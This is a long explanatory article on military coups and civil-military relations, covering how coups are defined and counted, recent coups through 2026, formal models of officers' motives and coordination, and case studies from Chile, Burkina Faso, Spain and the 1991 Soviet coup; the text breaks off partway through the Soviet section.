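# Civil-military relations and military coups: how armed forces seize power, what stops them, and what automation could change

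## What a coup is and how often coups happen

Civil-military relations is the field that studies how governments, societies and armed forces deal with one another, especially how civilians keep authority over the military. A military coup, in which soldiers overthrow the government they serve, is the most abrupt way for that authority to fail. A state needs forces strong enough to defeat its enemies, but forces that strong can also overthrow its government. A ruler who weakens the army to reduce the risk of a coup leaves the country more exposed to invaders and rebels. Political scientists call this tradeoff the guardianship dilemma.

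Its other common name, the "civil-military problematique", comes from the American political scientist Peter Feaver. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) later described the aim as a military strong enough to protect society and the state, yet obedient enough, and of the right size, not to threaten them. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes the problem as a double delegation, in which the public in a democracy hands authority to a government and the government hands the use of force to the military. People often delegate to experts they cannot fully supervise, such as surgeons, but the military can use force to settle a disagreement with the people it serves.

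Niger is a literal example of the dilemma. In July 2023 the presidential guard, whose job was to protect President Mohamed Bazoum, detained him, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took his place. On 29 August 2026 soldiers in the capital, Niamey, attacked Tchiani's forces and were defeated.

### Coups and the events that resemble them

A coup attempt is any illegal and open move by soldiers, or by other members of the state elite, to remove the serving chief executive. This standard definition comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011).

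A coup must target the country's leader. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Arturo Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so Powell and Thyne do not call it a coup. The plotters must come from inside the state but need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support across the army. A definition limited to soldiers would exclude his attempt, and would exclude failed attempts in particular, since civilian plotters who win over the army end up with soldiers on their side. Foreigners can back a coup but cannot be the main force removing the leader. The 1953 overthrow of Prime Minister Mosaddeq in Iran counts because Iranians carried it out, despite the CIA's influence, but the 1979 overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda does not, because the Tanzanian army drove him out. The attempt must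 also be illegal, which excludes cases like Thailand in 2008, when a general only advised the prime minister to resign. A coup does not have to involve deaths, and most attempts involve none.

In a *self-coup*, a leader who came to power legally seizes extra power illegally or refuses to leave office. In December 2022 President Pedro Castillo of Peru, facing impeachment, tried to dissolve Congress. The armed forces and the Constitutional Court rejected the move, and Congress removed him the same day.

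In a *mutiny*, soldiers defy their commanders without trying to replace the government. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), by the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, describes a 2025 mutiny in which a garrison at Termit, Niger, rebelled over living conditions and missing supplies, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. A *revolution* comes from the population rather than from within the state, as when mass protests that began with students drove South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, from office in 1960.

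Coups destroy *civilian control*, the arrangement in which civilian authorities decide when and how to use armed force and the military obeys, even when officers think the civilians are making a mistake. Feaver writes that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". In April 1951, for example, President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for publicly contesting his policy in the Korean War. MacArthur was a hero to much of the country, but he gave up his command and returned to the United States.

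Real events do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. In Madagascar in October 2025, weeks of street protest led to a mutiny by an army unit, which then took control of the capital and put its colonel in power. The Niger fighting of August 2026 is harder to classify. The news agency AP (2026) reported an attempted mutiny by young soldiers angry about worsening militant violence, who took officers hostage at the airport base. Ben Hammou called it an apparent attempt to seize power, and Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it in their data as a coup attempt. The classification depends on what the soldiers wanted, which is hard to establish because the junta killed or arrested dozens of them.

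### How researchers count them

Powell and Thyne started from fourteen earlier lists, which differed widely. After setting aside the entries they could match by date, they had 1,259 alleged coups to check against newspapers and histories. Roughly 810 failed the check. The 450 that passed, plus seven cases missing from the earlier lists, made a dataset of 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. The reasons for rejection show how broadly the word "coup" had been used.

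| Reason for rejection | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 | |
| Plot or rumour with no open move | 167 | Haiti, 2000: the government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 | El Salvador, 1981: the FMLN guerrillas launched their first major offensive |
| Self-coup | 52 | Syria, 1962: Premier Khaled el-Azm reached for powers outside the constitution |
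| Target was not the chief executive | 46 | South Vietnam, 1964: officers dissolved the legislature but left the president in place |
| Legal change of leader | 45 | Syria, 1962: the assembly voted el-Azm into office |
| Popular protest | 43 | South Korea, 1960: students rioted against Rhee's government |
| Assassination from outside the government | 25 | Rwanda, 1994: killers outside the government assassinated President Habyarimana |
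| Foreign forces or mercenaries | 18 | Uganda, 1979: the Tanzanian army ousted Idi Amin |

Most of the remaining rejects had dates too vague to match to any particular event.

Powell and Thyne's decision to leave out plots affects their coup totals more than any other choice. Newspapers often miss plots, and governments have a motive to invent them, because a foiled conspiracy is a good excuse for emergency rule or jailing rivals. So Powell and Thyne count only visible attempts to take power.

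Powell and Thyne call an attempt successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone who applies the rule gets the same answer. The obvious alternative is to ask whether the plotters got the government they wanted. That requires knowing what they wanted, and coup leaders nearly always say they want democracy and freedom. Sometimes they act on it, as in Mauritania, where the leaders of the 2005 coup held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

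The other large register, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, is much longer. Version 2.2.2 lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Even without the conspiracies, it has 880 events, compared with fewer than 500 in the Powell–Thyne data.

Some of the difference comes from the Cline Center's starting five years earlier, but more comes from which events it includes. It counts coups by rebels and self-coups, which it calls "auto-coups". Its researchers also reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne discarded and added 66 of them, plus another 47 after examining Colpus, a third dataset. The Cline Center classifies the assault on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 as an attempted auto-coup, which the Powell–Thyne rule would exclude because the president was the incumbent. Classifications can also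 change within one project. The Cline researchers first recorded a December 2022 event in Brazil as an attempted coup and later downgraded it to a conspiracy.

Both totals are valid, but they count different things, so anyone quoting "the number of coups" should say which one they mean. The shorter list is better for studying what happens once soldiers act, because it includes only open attempts and leaves out plots known only from a government's claim to have uncovered them.

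### How often, where, and with what success

Of the 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, Africa had 169 and the Americas 145, together more than two thirds. The Middle East had 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Ninety-four states had at least one attempt. Successful coups have also occurred well beyond Africa and Latin America. The Pew Research Center, using figures from the Center for Systemic Peace, counted 77 countries with at least one successful coup since the Second World War. Thailand had the most, with ten.

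Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another twelve in 1966. The 2000s had only about three dozen attempts, and the decline continued afterwards. A later tally from the same data, in *Coups and Regimes*, gives 491 attempts since 1950. If that tally runs to about 2024 and the older entries have not changed much, the average fell from seven or eight attempts a year before 2011 to between two and three a year afterwards. The 491 attempts occurred over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4%.

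By Powell and Thyne's count, 227 of 457 coup attempts succeeded, or 49.7%. Success rates are similar across regions, ranging from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia, excluding Europe, where only four of twelve attempts succeeded. The rate has changed over time, and from 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded.

The success rate of about one in two depends heavily on when a plot starts to count as an attempt. In the Cline figures, the rate is 54% if conspiracies are left out and 41% if each one counts as a failure. Plotters also choose when to act. Because failure can mean prison, exile or death, officers who expect to lose mostly don't try, and so don't appear in any dataset. An average group of discontented officers would surely succeed less than half the time.

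Some coup attempts may also go unreported. Powell and Thyne cite the *New York Times* for 77% of their entries, and a coup that fails overnight in a country with few foreign reporters is much easier to miss than a change of president. They checked for this bias by testing whether the events they could not verify clustered in particular regions or years, and found no statistically significant pattern. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covers only events that some earlier scholar had already recorded, so it cannot detect the ones that everybody missed.

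### The coups since 2020

After a quiet decade, successful coups became more common again in August 2020. Eleven fit the definition between then and early December 2026.

| Date | Country | Outgoing leader | Coup leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2020 | Mali | President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta | Colonel Assimi Goïta |
| 1 February 2021 | Myanmar | State Counsellor Aung San Suu Kyi | General Min Aung Hlaing |
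| 24 May 2021 | Mali | Interim President Bah N'Daw | Colonel Assimi Goïta |
| 5 September 2021 | Guinea | President Alpha Condé | Colonel Mamady Doumbouya |
| 25 October 2021 | Sudan | Prime Minister Abdalla Hamdok | General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan |
| 24 January 2022 | Burkina Faso | President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré | Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba |
| 30 September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Interim President Damiba | Captain Ibrahim Traoré |
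| 26 July 2023 | Niger | President Mohamed Bazoum | General Abdourahamane Tchiani |
| 30 August 2023 | Gabon | President Ali Bongo Ondimba | General Brice Oligui Nguema |
| 14 October 2025 | Madagascar | President Andry Rajoelina | Colonel Michael Randrianirina |
| 26 November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | President Umaro Sissoco Embaló | General Horta Inta-A |

Ten of the eleven happened in Africa, most of them in or near the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Chad usually appears on maps of this "coup belt" too, but it is a borderline case. President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, and the army said he died of wounds suffered at the front. There was therefore no sitting executive to unseat when a military council installed his son.

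Other attempts failed, including those in Niger in March 2021 (two days before Bazoum's inauguration), Bolivia in June 2024, Benin in December 2025, and Niger again in August 2026. Some of the best-known upheavals of these years are excluded because they were not coups. Rebels rather than insiders overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024, and American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

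The cluster of eleven successful coups in a little over six years is small by the standards of the 1960s, when eleven was an ordinary total for a single year such as 1963, but it is large compared with the 2010s. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024 in the Powell–Thyne data, 18 more than at the end of 2010. Nine of the coups in the table fall between 2011 and 2024, all within three years, which leaves about nine from 2011 to mid-2020. The rate therefore rose from roughly one a year to three a year, then fell to zero in 2024 before the two coups of late 2025.

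### Who leads them

In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) identified the leaders of 474 successful and failed coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them, and civilians led only a small number. High-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders, but a substantial share held middle or low ranks.

The recent cases fit this pattern. Generals led five of the eleven coups in the table, colonels or lieutenant colonels led another five, and a captain led one. Rank is a rough measure of seniority, since a colonel may be one of hundreds in a large army but close to the top of a small one. Still, Captain Traoré was far from the top of Burkina Faso's army when he removed Damiba, who had held power for only eight months. In Niger in August 2026, the challenge again came from the lower ranks. Ben Hammou points to the alleged role of junior officers and frontline soldiers,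 some of them from the south-west, where the local branch of Islamic State has inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. They were challenging a junta of generals who had taken power three years earlier promising to win that war.

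## Why officers move against a government

Losing a war gives soldiers a reason to turn on their government, but most armies that lose wars never attempt a coup. Officers also need a fair chance that the coup will succeed. Researchers therefore separate *motive*, what officers would gain by acting, from *opportunity*, how likely they are to succeed.

Both fit into a single comparison. Suppose a coup succeeds with probability π. Success brings power worth V, and failure brings a penalty F, such as prison, exile or death. Staying loyal pays w, which covers salary, rank and privileges, and also whatever satisfaction an officer gets from serving a government he approves of. He stays loyal as long as

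w ≥ πV − (1 − π)F

Under the *no-coup condition*, an officer stays loyal if loyalty is worth at least as much to him as he expects to gain from a coup. Suppose success is worth V = 10 to him and failure would lose him F = 4. With an even chance of success, he expects 5 − 2 = 3 from a coup, so loyalty has to be worth at least 3. If his chance rises to 0.7, he expects 7 − 1.2 = 5.8, so the reward needed to keep him loyal nearly doubles even though his grievances haven't changed. Nobody can measure V or F for a real general, so the condition is mainly useful for working out whether a change makes a coup more or less attractive. *When to Expect a Coup D’État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) sorts the proposed causes of coups with a similar formula from the economics of crime.

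### What officers want

Many grievances concern the army itself. In January 1972 Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew Ghana's elected prime minister, Kofi Busia, and complained publicly that Busia's austerity had taken away soldiers' amenities. Officers also defend the army's control over its own discipline, promotions and postings. In March 1964 Brazil's president, João Goulart, granted amnesty to sailors who had mutinied. Many officers saw this as an attack on military discipline, and the army overthrew him within days.

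Fear of a purge changes the calculation more than a pay cut does. Suppose the officer in the example learns that the president plans to jail him. Loyalty is now worth −4 to him, the same as a failed coup. Even a coup with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, which is better than staying loyal. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) recounts how President Milton Obote of Uganda came to fear General Idi Amin and demoted him. Amin overthrew Obote in January 1971. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) repeats a common account that the firing of the head of the presidential guard set off Niger's 2023 coup.

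Ideology affects both what an officer gains from staying loyal and what he gains from a coup. If he thinks the government is ruining the country, he gets less from serving it and values its removal even if he gains no office himself.

A failing war can combine several of these motives, as it did in Portugal. By 1974 the army had spent more than a decade fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea, and was not close to winning. But the captains who organised the coup of April 1974 had first come together the year before over promotions, a grievance that coup leaders rarely mention in their speeches. A decree had let conscript officers overtake career officers in seniority. The captains' opposition to the war and the dictatorship became prominent later.

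### Which conditions raise the risk

Poverty has long been suspected of causing coups. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that governments of poorer countries were significantly more likely to fall to a coup, and that one coup made further coups more likely, a pattern known as the *coup trap*. A successful coup shows other officers that troops will follow and that the new rulers can survive. It also installs a government with no stronger claim to obedience than the next group of plotters would have.

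About 80% of the countries that have had a coup attempt have had more than one, according to Cebotari and colleagues, and Bolivia has had 23. Londregan and Poole found little sign that coups slowed economic growth, but Tucker and Aya (2026), in *Political Fragility*, estimate that a coup can cut growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years, partly because of sanctions. If they are right, a coup also raises the risk of another by slowing growth.

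Scholars have proposed around a hundred causes of coups, and a researcher who favours one can often find a set of control variables that makes it look significant. Gassebner and colleagues tried to prevent this by using *extreme bounds analysis*. They took 66 proposed causes from earlier studies and tested them on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every regression included seven of these as standard variables, among them income, growth and democracy. They tested each of the other 59 alongside every possible combination of up to three of the rest, which required more than three million regressions. A cause passed if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

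They did this twice, first allowing for fixed differences between regions and then for fixed differences between countries. The second version effectively compared each country with itself at other times.

| Factor | Associated with | Passed, regional version | Passed, country version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crises | More coups | Yes | Yes |
| Purges | More coups | Yes | Yes |
| State repression | More coups | Yes | Yes |
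| Perceived instability and political violence | More coups | Yes | Yes |
| Slow economic growth | More coups | Yes | Yes |
| Any previous coup | More coups | Yes | No |
| General strikes | More coups | Yes | No |
| Riots | More coups | No | Yes |
| Civil war | More coups | No | Yes |
| Longer-lived regime | More coups | No | Yes |
| Secure property rights | Fewer coups | Yes | Yes |
| Democratic neighbours | Fewer coups | Yes | Yes |
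| Faster population growth | Fewer coups | Yes | Yes |
| Larger population | Fewer coups | No | Yes |
| Income per head | No robust link | No | No |
| Democracy | No robust link | No | No |

Government crises have the firmest link to coup attempts. The overall rate of attempts is about 4% a year, or roughly 0.33% a month. One more government crisis in a year goes with a monthly risk about 0.6 percentage points higher, which is more than double the overall rate. Economic growth has a much smaller effect. A ten-point fall, which would be a severe slump, adds only about 0.15 points.

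Political deadlock is a typical crisis of this kind. In Niger in January 1996, Colonel Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara seized power after a long standoff between the president and a prime minister from the opposing camp had paralysed the government. A deadlock gives officers an excuse to act and raises their chances of success, because few people will fight for a government that has stopped working. Still, the strength of the link is not very surprising, since a "government crisis" is close to being the first stage of a coup.

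Gassebner and colleagues found that coups are more common under repressive governments, which is harder to reconcile with the no-coup condition. These governments punish failed plotters more harshly, so F is higher and coups should be rarer. One possible reason for the finding is that, as with purges, harsh punishment deters an officer only if he can avoid it by staying loyal. Another is that frightened rulers jail and purge people because they have noticed a plot, so the threat of a coup causes the repression. The method finds only correlations, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

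Poverty is a good marker of coup risk, even though income failed the test by Gassebner and colleagues. Cebotari and colleagues put the average chance of at least one coup at 28% for the poorest fifth of countries and under 5% for the richest. Income probably failed because much of its influence comes through factors that the regressions hold constant, such as past coups and slow growth. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a variable can fail their test and still matter. The same caution applies to the size and budget of the armed forces and to coup-proofing, which also failed.

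LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, ranks the military's existing influence in government as the most important predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. This finding is a little circular, because soldiers often hold that influence thanks to an earlier coup. A coup in the past five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. Declining electoral competition also raised the risk, especially in *hybrid regimes*, which hold elections but rig them or ignore the results. Surprisingly, stronger judicial constraints on the executive raised it too. The students speculate that ruling groups in such countries use the courts as weapons.

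In the LSE study, growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own, whereas Cebotari and colleagues, who trained machine-learning models on data from more than 190 countries, give weak growth and high inflation a leading role. The findings overlap, however, because rising poverty did raise the risk in hybrid regimes in the LSE study, and Cebotari and colleagues find that economic shocks do most damage where institutions are already weak. A recession might lead to a coup if it leaves a fragile government unable to pay its soldiers, but not in a country like Denmark.

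### Why governments fail to buy loyalty

If loyalty has a price, a government could simply pay it. Three formal models describe what gets in the way.

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, focus on whether soldiers can trust the government's promises. A stronger army has a better chance of seizing power, so it needs a higher wage to stay loyal, with part of it paid in the future. According to Amegashie's summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (2014), rulers pay the future wage if they can commit to it and otherwise keep the army small. In the numerical example, a government whose promises are believable only up to 3 cannot secure the loyalty of an army with a 0.7 chance of success. It has to shrink the army until the chance is back at 0.5, even if the borders need more troops. McMahon and Slantchev object that this explains weak armies but not coups, because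 the ruler in the model always finds a way to prevent one.

Officers may also move against a government when bargaining over their privileges fails. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) starts from the fact that police can handle everyday repression but only soldiers can put down a mass uprising. A dictator who depends on soldiers for this also gives them the resources to threaten him, and they use that leverage to demand privileges. A ruler who faces little threat of an uprising can keep the army weak and out of politics, as Tunisia's presidents did. If the threat is enormous, he gives the army whatever it asks for, so it has no need of a coup. Bargaining broke down in Cuba in 1936, when President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. Congress impeached him at the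 request of the army chief, Fulgencio Batista.

Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, predicts that military intervention is most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat, because neither the government nor the military is then sure how far it can push the other. His data support the prediction. He describes this bargaining as brinkmanship and uses Pakistan to show that elected leaders engage in it too. In 1998 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had recently won a landslide election, forced out an army chief who wanted a permanent role for the army in security policy. In 1999, after India defeated Pakistan in the Kargil war and as his own popularity was fading, Sharif tried to dismiss the next army chief, Pervez Musharraf, but the army removed Sharif instead.

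McMahon and Slantchev challenge the guardianship dilemma by pointing out that a general who seizes power must still face the threat that made a strong army necessary. They call this threat "external," but it can be a foreign enemy or a domestic rebellion.

In their model, absolute power is worth 1, the general's current position is worth b, and launching a coup costs him c. He keeps his position only if he beats the enemy, with probability q. A coup succeeds with probability π, but he enjoys power only if he then beats the enemy too. He therefore stays loyal if

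qb ≥ qπ − c

With b = 0.25, c = 0.3 and π = 0.9, an officer facing a weak enemy that he beats nine times in ten gets 0.225 from loyalty and 0.51 from a coup, so he attempts the coup. Against a strong enemy that he beats only three times in ten, loyalty is worth 0.075 and a coup −0.03, so he stays loyal. The strong enemy reduces the value of both power and his present job, but the cost of the coup, c, stays the same.

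McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler who knows how serious a threat is can always avoid a coup. If the threat is grave, she can arm her general fully, but if it is moderate, she may have to keep him weaker than the country's defence requires. In their account, coups happen because rulers misjudge the threat. Generals usually know more about the enemy, so a ruler may build a large army against a threat that its commander knows to be small. The argument fits evidence that coups are rarer during wars and international crises, although other explanations fit it too, such as soldiers being away at the front.

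All three models assume that a disloyal army stages a coup. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine argues that an army can also abandon a ruler by standing aside during an uprising, and that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime.

### Chile, 1973

Chile lacked some of the usual risk factors for a coup. It was not especially poor, and elected civilians had governed it since 1932. In 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the presidency with little more than a third of the vote. By 1973 output was falling, inflation had passed 300% a year, truck owners were on strike, and the government had taken over hundreds of firms and farms. Allende's opponents controlled Congress but lacked the two-thirds majority in the Senate needed to remove him. On 22 August the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 for a resolution that accused the government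 of breaking the constitution and called on the armed forces, among others, to help end the breaches.

Pay explains little about the 1973 coup in Chile, since Allende had raised military pay. Many officers were fiercely anti-communist, and the CIA had been funding Allende's opponents. Officers also feared for the military's autonomy because they believed left-wing parties were recruiting among sailors and arming workers.

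In Chile in 1973, officers' grievances against President Salvador Allende changed little between June and September, but their chance of overthrowing him rose greatly. On 29 June, a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace. The army's commander, General Carlos Prats, believed that soldiers must obey the constitution, and he led loyal troops who defeated the rebels within hours. As long as he stayed, plotters faced a fight inside the army. But he lost the support of his generals and resigned on 23 August. Allende, who thought Augusto Pinochet loyal, made him the new commander. On 11 September the army, navy, air force and national police acted together to seize power, and Allende died in the palace.

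### Burkina Faso, 2022

Burkina Faso fits the statistical profile far better. It was one of the world's poorest countries, soldiers had seized power there five times between 1966 and 1987, and jihadist insurgents had been gaining ground for years. The LSE model gave it a high probability of a coup because nine of the ten most similar past cases were followed by one.

On 14 November 2021 insurgents killed about fifty gendarmes at Inata, in northern Burkina Faso. The garrison had told headquarters that it was running out of food. President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré changed his government and some commanders, but on 23 January 2022 soldiers mutinied in several barracks, demanding more troops, better care for the wounded and new army chiefs. Lieutenant Colonel Damiba took power the next day, but he did no better against the insurgents. On 26 September they ambushed a supply convoy near Gaskindé,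 and four days later Captain Traoré overthrew Damiba, citing much the same complaint.

This case fits McMahon and Slantchev's model poorly, because the officers rebelled despite a grave and obvious threat. The likely reason is that in their model, the general has the same chance against the enemy whether or not he takes over. Burkina Faso's officers blamed the president for the army's defeats and expected to fight better without him. Suppose that in the example above, the general thinks a coup would raise his chance against the strong enemy from 0.3 to 0.8. The coup is now worth 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42 to him, against 0.075 for loyalty. He would act on this belief even if it were wrong, as Damiba's was.

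A failing war explains the region's other coups less well. Mali's 2020 coup followed military losses, but also months of mass protest over a disputed election. Its 2021 coup began hours after the interim president dropped two of the junta's officers from the cabinet. Guinea had no jihadist insurgency, and its president had changed the constitution to win a third term. In Niger, insurgent violence had been easing in the months before the guard commander seized power, so his reported dismissal is the more convincing explanation.

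## How soldiers choose sides once a coup begins

When a coup begins, most of the army has usually joined neither side. The plotters have the units they recruited in secret, the government has the forces it can still reach, and every other commander has to decide what to do. These *uncommitted units* often settle the outcome, because together they can outgun both sides. Scholars explain these units' choices by comparing a coup to a battle, a vote among officers, or a coordination game.

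### Battle, vote or coordination

The best-known version of the battle account is in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), by the strategist Edward Luttwak. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Luttwak emphasised secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill, and assumed that the more competent side would probably win. Some statistical evidence fits this view. *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, which uses data on leaders' fates during coups from 1950 to 2017, finds that attempts succeed significantly more often when the plotters capture the leader.

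The two sides in a coup behave differently from enemies in a war. They belong to the same army and both want to run the country afterwards, so neither wants to wreck it. Once one side starts to win, the other mostly surrenders or flees.

In the vote account of coups, officers back the side whose cause they prefer. A historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the plot of 20 July 1944 was the country's "last ballot", in which only the generals voted and nearly all chose Hitler. If this account is right, a coup against a hated government should succeed even when the plotters are poorly organised.

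In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects both accounts. He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, most of them about seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Singh describes a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation where, as Good Authority quotes him, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Driving is an everyday example, because everyone driving on the same side of the road matters far more than which side it is.

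Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little effect on which side they supported. They tried to predict the winner, both for their own sake and because they felt responsible for their soldiers. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that an officer's main concern is to avoid a civil war. Both aims give officers a reason to join the expected winner, because if nearly the whole army ends up on one side, an officer who joins that side is safe and has nobody left to fight.

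The predictions of these accounts differ most clearly for a popular, well-armed plot that every commander expects to fail. Such a plot should succeed if a coup is a battle or a vote, but collapse if a coup is a coordination game.

### A commander's decision

Suppose a commander has to pick a side before he knows whether the coup will succeed. He loses 10 points if his side loses, whichever side it is. He gains 2 if he joins a coup that succeeds, because the new rulers will promote him, and 1 if he stays loyal and the government survives.

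| | Coup succeeds | Government survives |
|---|---|---|
| He joins the coup | 2 | −10 |
| He stays loyal | −10 | 1 |

If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth 2p − 10(1 − p), or 12p − 10. Staying loyal is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. He joins if joining is worth more, which is true when p is greater than 11/23, or about 0.48.

Tripling his reward for joining a successful coup, from 2 to 6, lowers the threshold only to 11/27, about 0.41. Removing the reward entirely raises it only to 11/21, about 0.52. So a commander who is indifferent to the plotters' cause and one who is enthusiastic about it make the same choice unless they put the odds between 0.41 and 0.52. A convincing rumour that raises their estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 changes both their minds.

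Beliefs matter more than preferences here because the penalty for losing is so large. Without that penalty, the threshold would be 1/3 with a reward of 2 and 1/7 with a reward of 6, and officers' opinions of the plotters would matter much more. The vote account may therefore work better in countries where officers who back the wrong side lose only their next promotion.

Many commanders can also stay in barracks. Suppose either winner would forgive this, so its payoff is 0 whatever happens. The commander with a reward of 2 now joins the coup only if p exceeds 10/12, about 0.83, and fights for the government only if p is below 1/11, about 0.09. Between those values, he stays in barracks. This helps explain why a few hundred soldiers can hold a capital for hours while an army of tens of thousands does nothing, and why plotters can benefit from passive support.

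So far we have treated p as fixed, but it depends on what the other commanders do. Imagine ten commanders with the payoffs in the table, and a coup that succeeds if at least six of them join. If each expects the other nine to join, all ten join and the coup succeeds. If each expects the others to stay loyal, nobody joins and the coup fails, even though the weapons and political opinions are the same as before.

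Economists use *global games* to work out which of the two outcomes will happen. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies this method to coups. In its model, a regime's strength is the share of potential participants who must join to overthrow it. Each person has a slightly different estimate of that strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough. When the differences between estimates become very small, the coup succeeds if the required share is no more than b/(1 + b), where b is the gain from joining a successful coup divided by the loss from joining a failed one. This limit is half of the potential participants when b = 1 and two thirds when b = 2.

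Preferences matter more in this model than in the example above, because people who stay out lose nothing if the coup succeeds. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have found only limited support for global games' predictions about behaviour.

### Why both sides want to be on the air

Plotters in very different countries have tried to seize the radio or television station early, even though it has almost no military value. Singh explains this with *common knowledge*, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on.

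Suppose each of the ten commanders gets a private phone call saying that the chief of staff has joined the coup. Each may believe it, but none knows whether the other nine got the same call, so none can be confident that the others will act. If the chief of staff instead announces on national radio that he has joined, every commander learns this and also knows that the other nine have heard it.

Singh therefore thinks these broadcasts are mainly for other soldiers, even when they address the nation. Plotters typically claim that they already control the country and that resistance would be pointless. The claim is usually premature, but it can become true if enough commanders believe it. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh adds that a general who shows his face is more convincing than an anonymous statement, since people assume he would not take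 the risk unless he expected to win.

A government can defeat a coup by the same means. In April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to abandon President Nicolás Maduro. His dawn video spread on Twitter and showed a few low-ranking soldiers behind him. Singh argued in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that no commander could tell how many others had seen it, and that few officers would risk military intelligence catching them following Guaidó's account. He thought Maduro also responded weakly, waiting about twelve hours to appear on television.

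A small group can create common knowledge without a broadcast if its members can meet. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review essay discussing Singh's book, recounts how senior officers in Ghana wanted to remove General Acheampong but could not all meet without him because that would have looked suspicious. Acheampong then sent one of the generals a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, and in July 1978 the officers removed Acheampong in his own office without bloodshed.

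### Spain, 1981

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police, into the lower house of parliament while it was voting on a new prime minister. They took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets, but most of Spain's other regional commanders waited.

The plotters had told other officers that King Juan Carlos supported them. Even officers who disliked democracy tended to respect the king, because he was commander-in-chief and the dictator Francisco Franco had chosen him as successor. If the king supported the coup, a commander could expect the rest of the army to follow.

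Juan Carlos spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders to tell them that he opposed the coup. Shortly after one in the morning he said so on television, in uniform. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

Singh credits the king's broadcast with defeating the coup, which is probably a little too strong, because the telephone calls had already secured the loyalty of many commanders and nearly seven hours had passed since Tejero entered parliament. But a commander who had privately promised the king his loyalty still did not know whether the others would obey. After the broadcast, he knew they had all heard the same order. The battle account does not easily explain this case, since Tejero was holding the entire government at gunpoint when his coup collapsed.

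### The Soviet Union, 1991

In August 1991 the Soviet coup plotters had nearly every advantage that Tejero had lacked. Their committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea, sent tanks into Moscow and announced on state television that they had taken over, but the coup failed within three days.

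The committee did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, or cut him off from the outside world. He climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament to denounce the coup, and the state evening news showed him doing it. The same day, the committee held a televised press conference where the hands of its nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, visibly shook.

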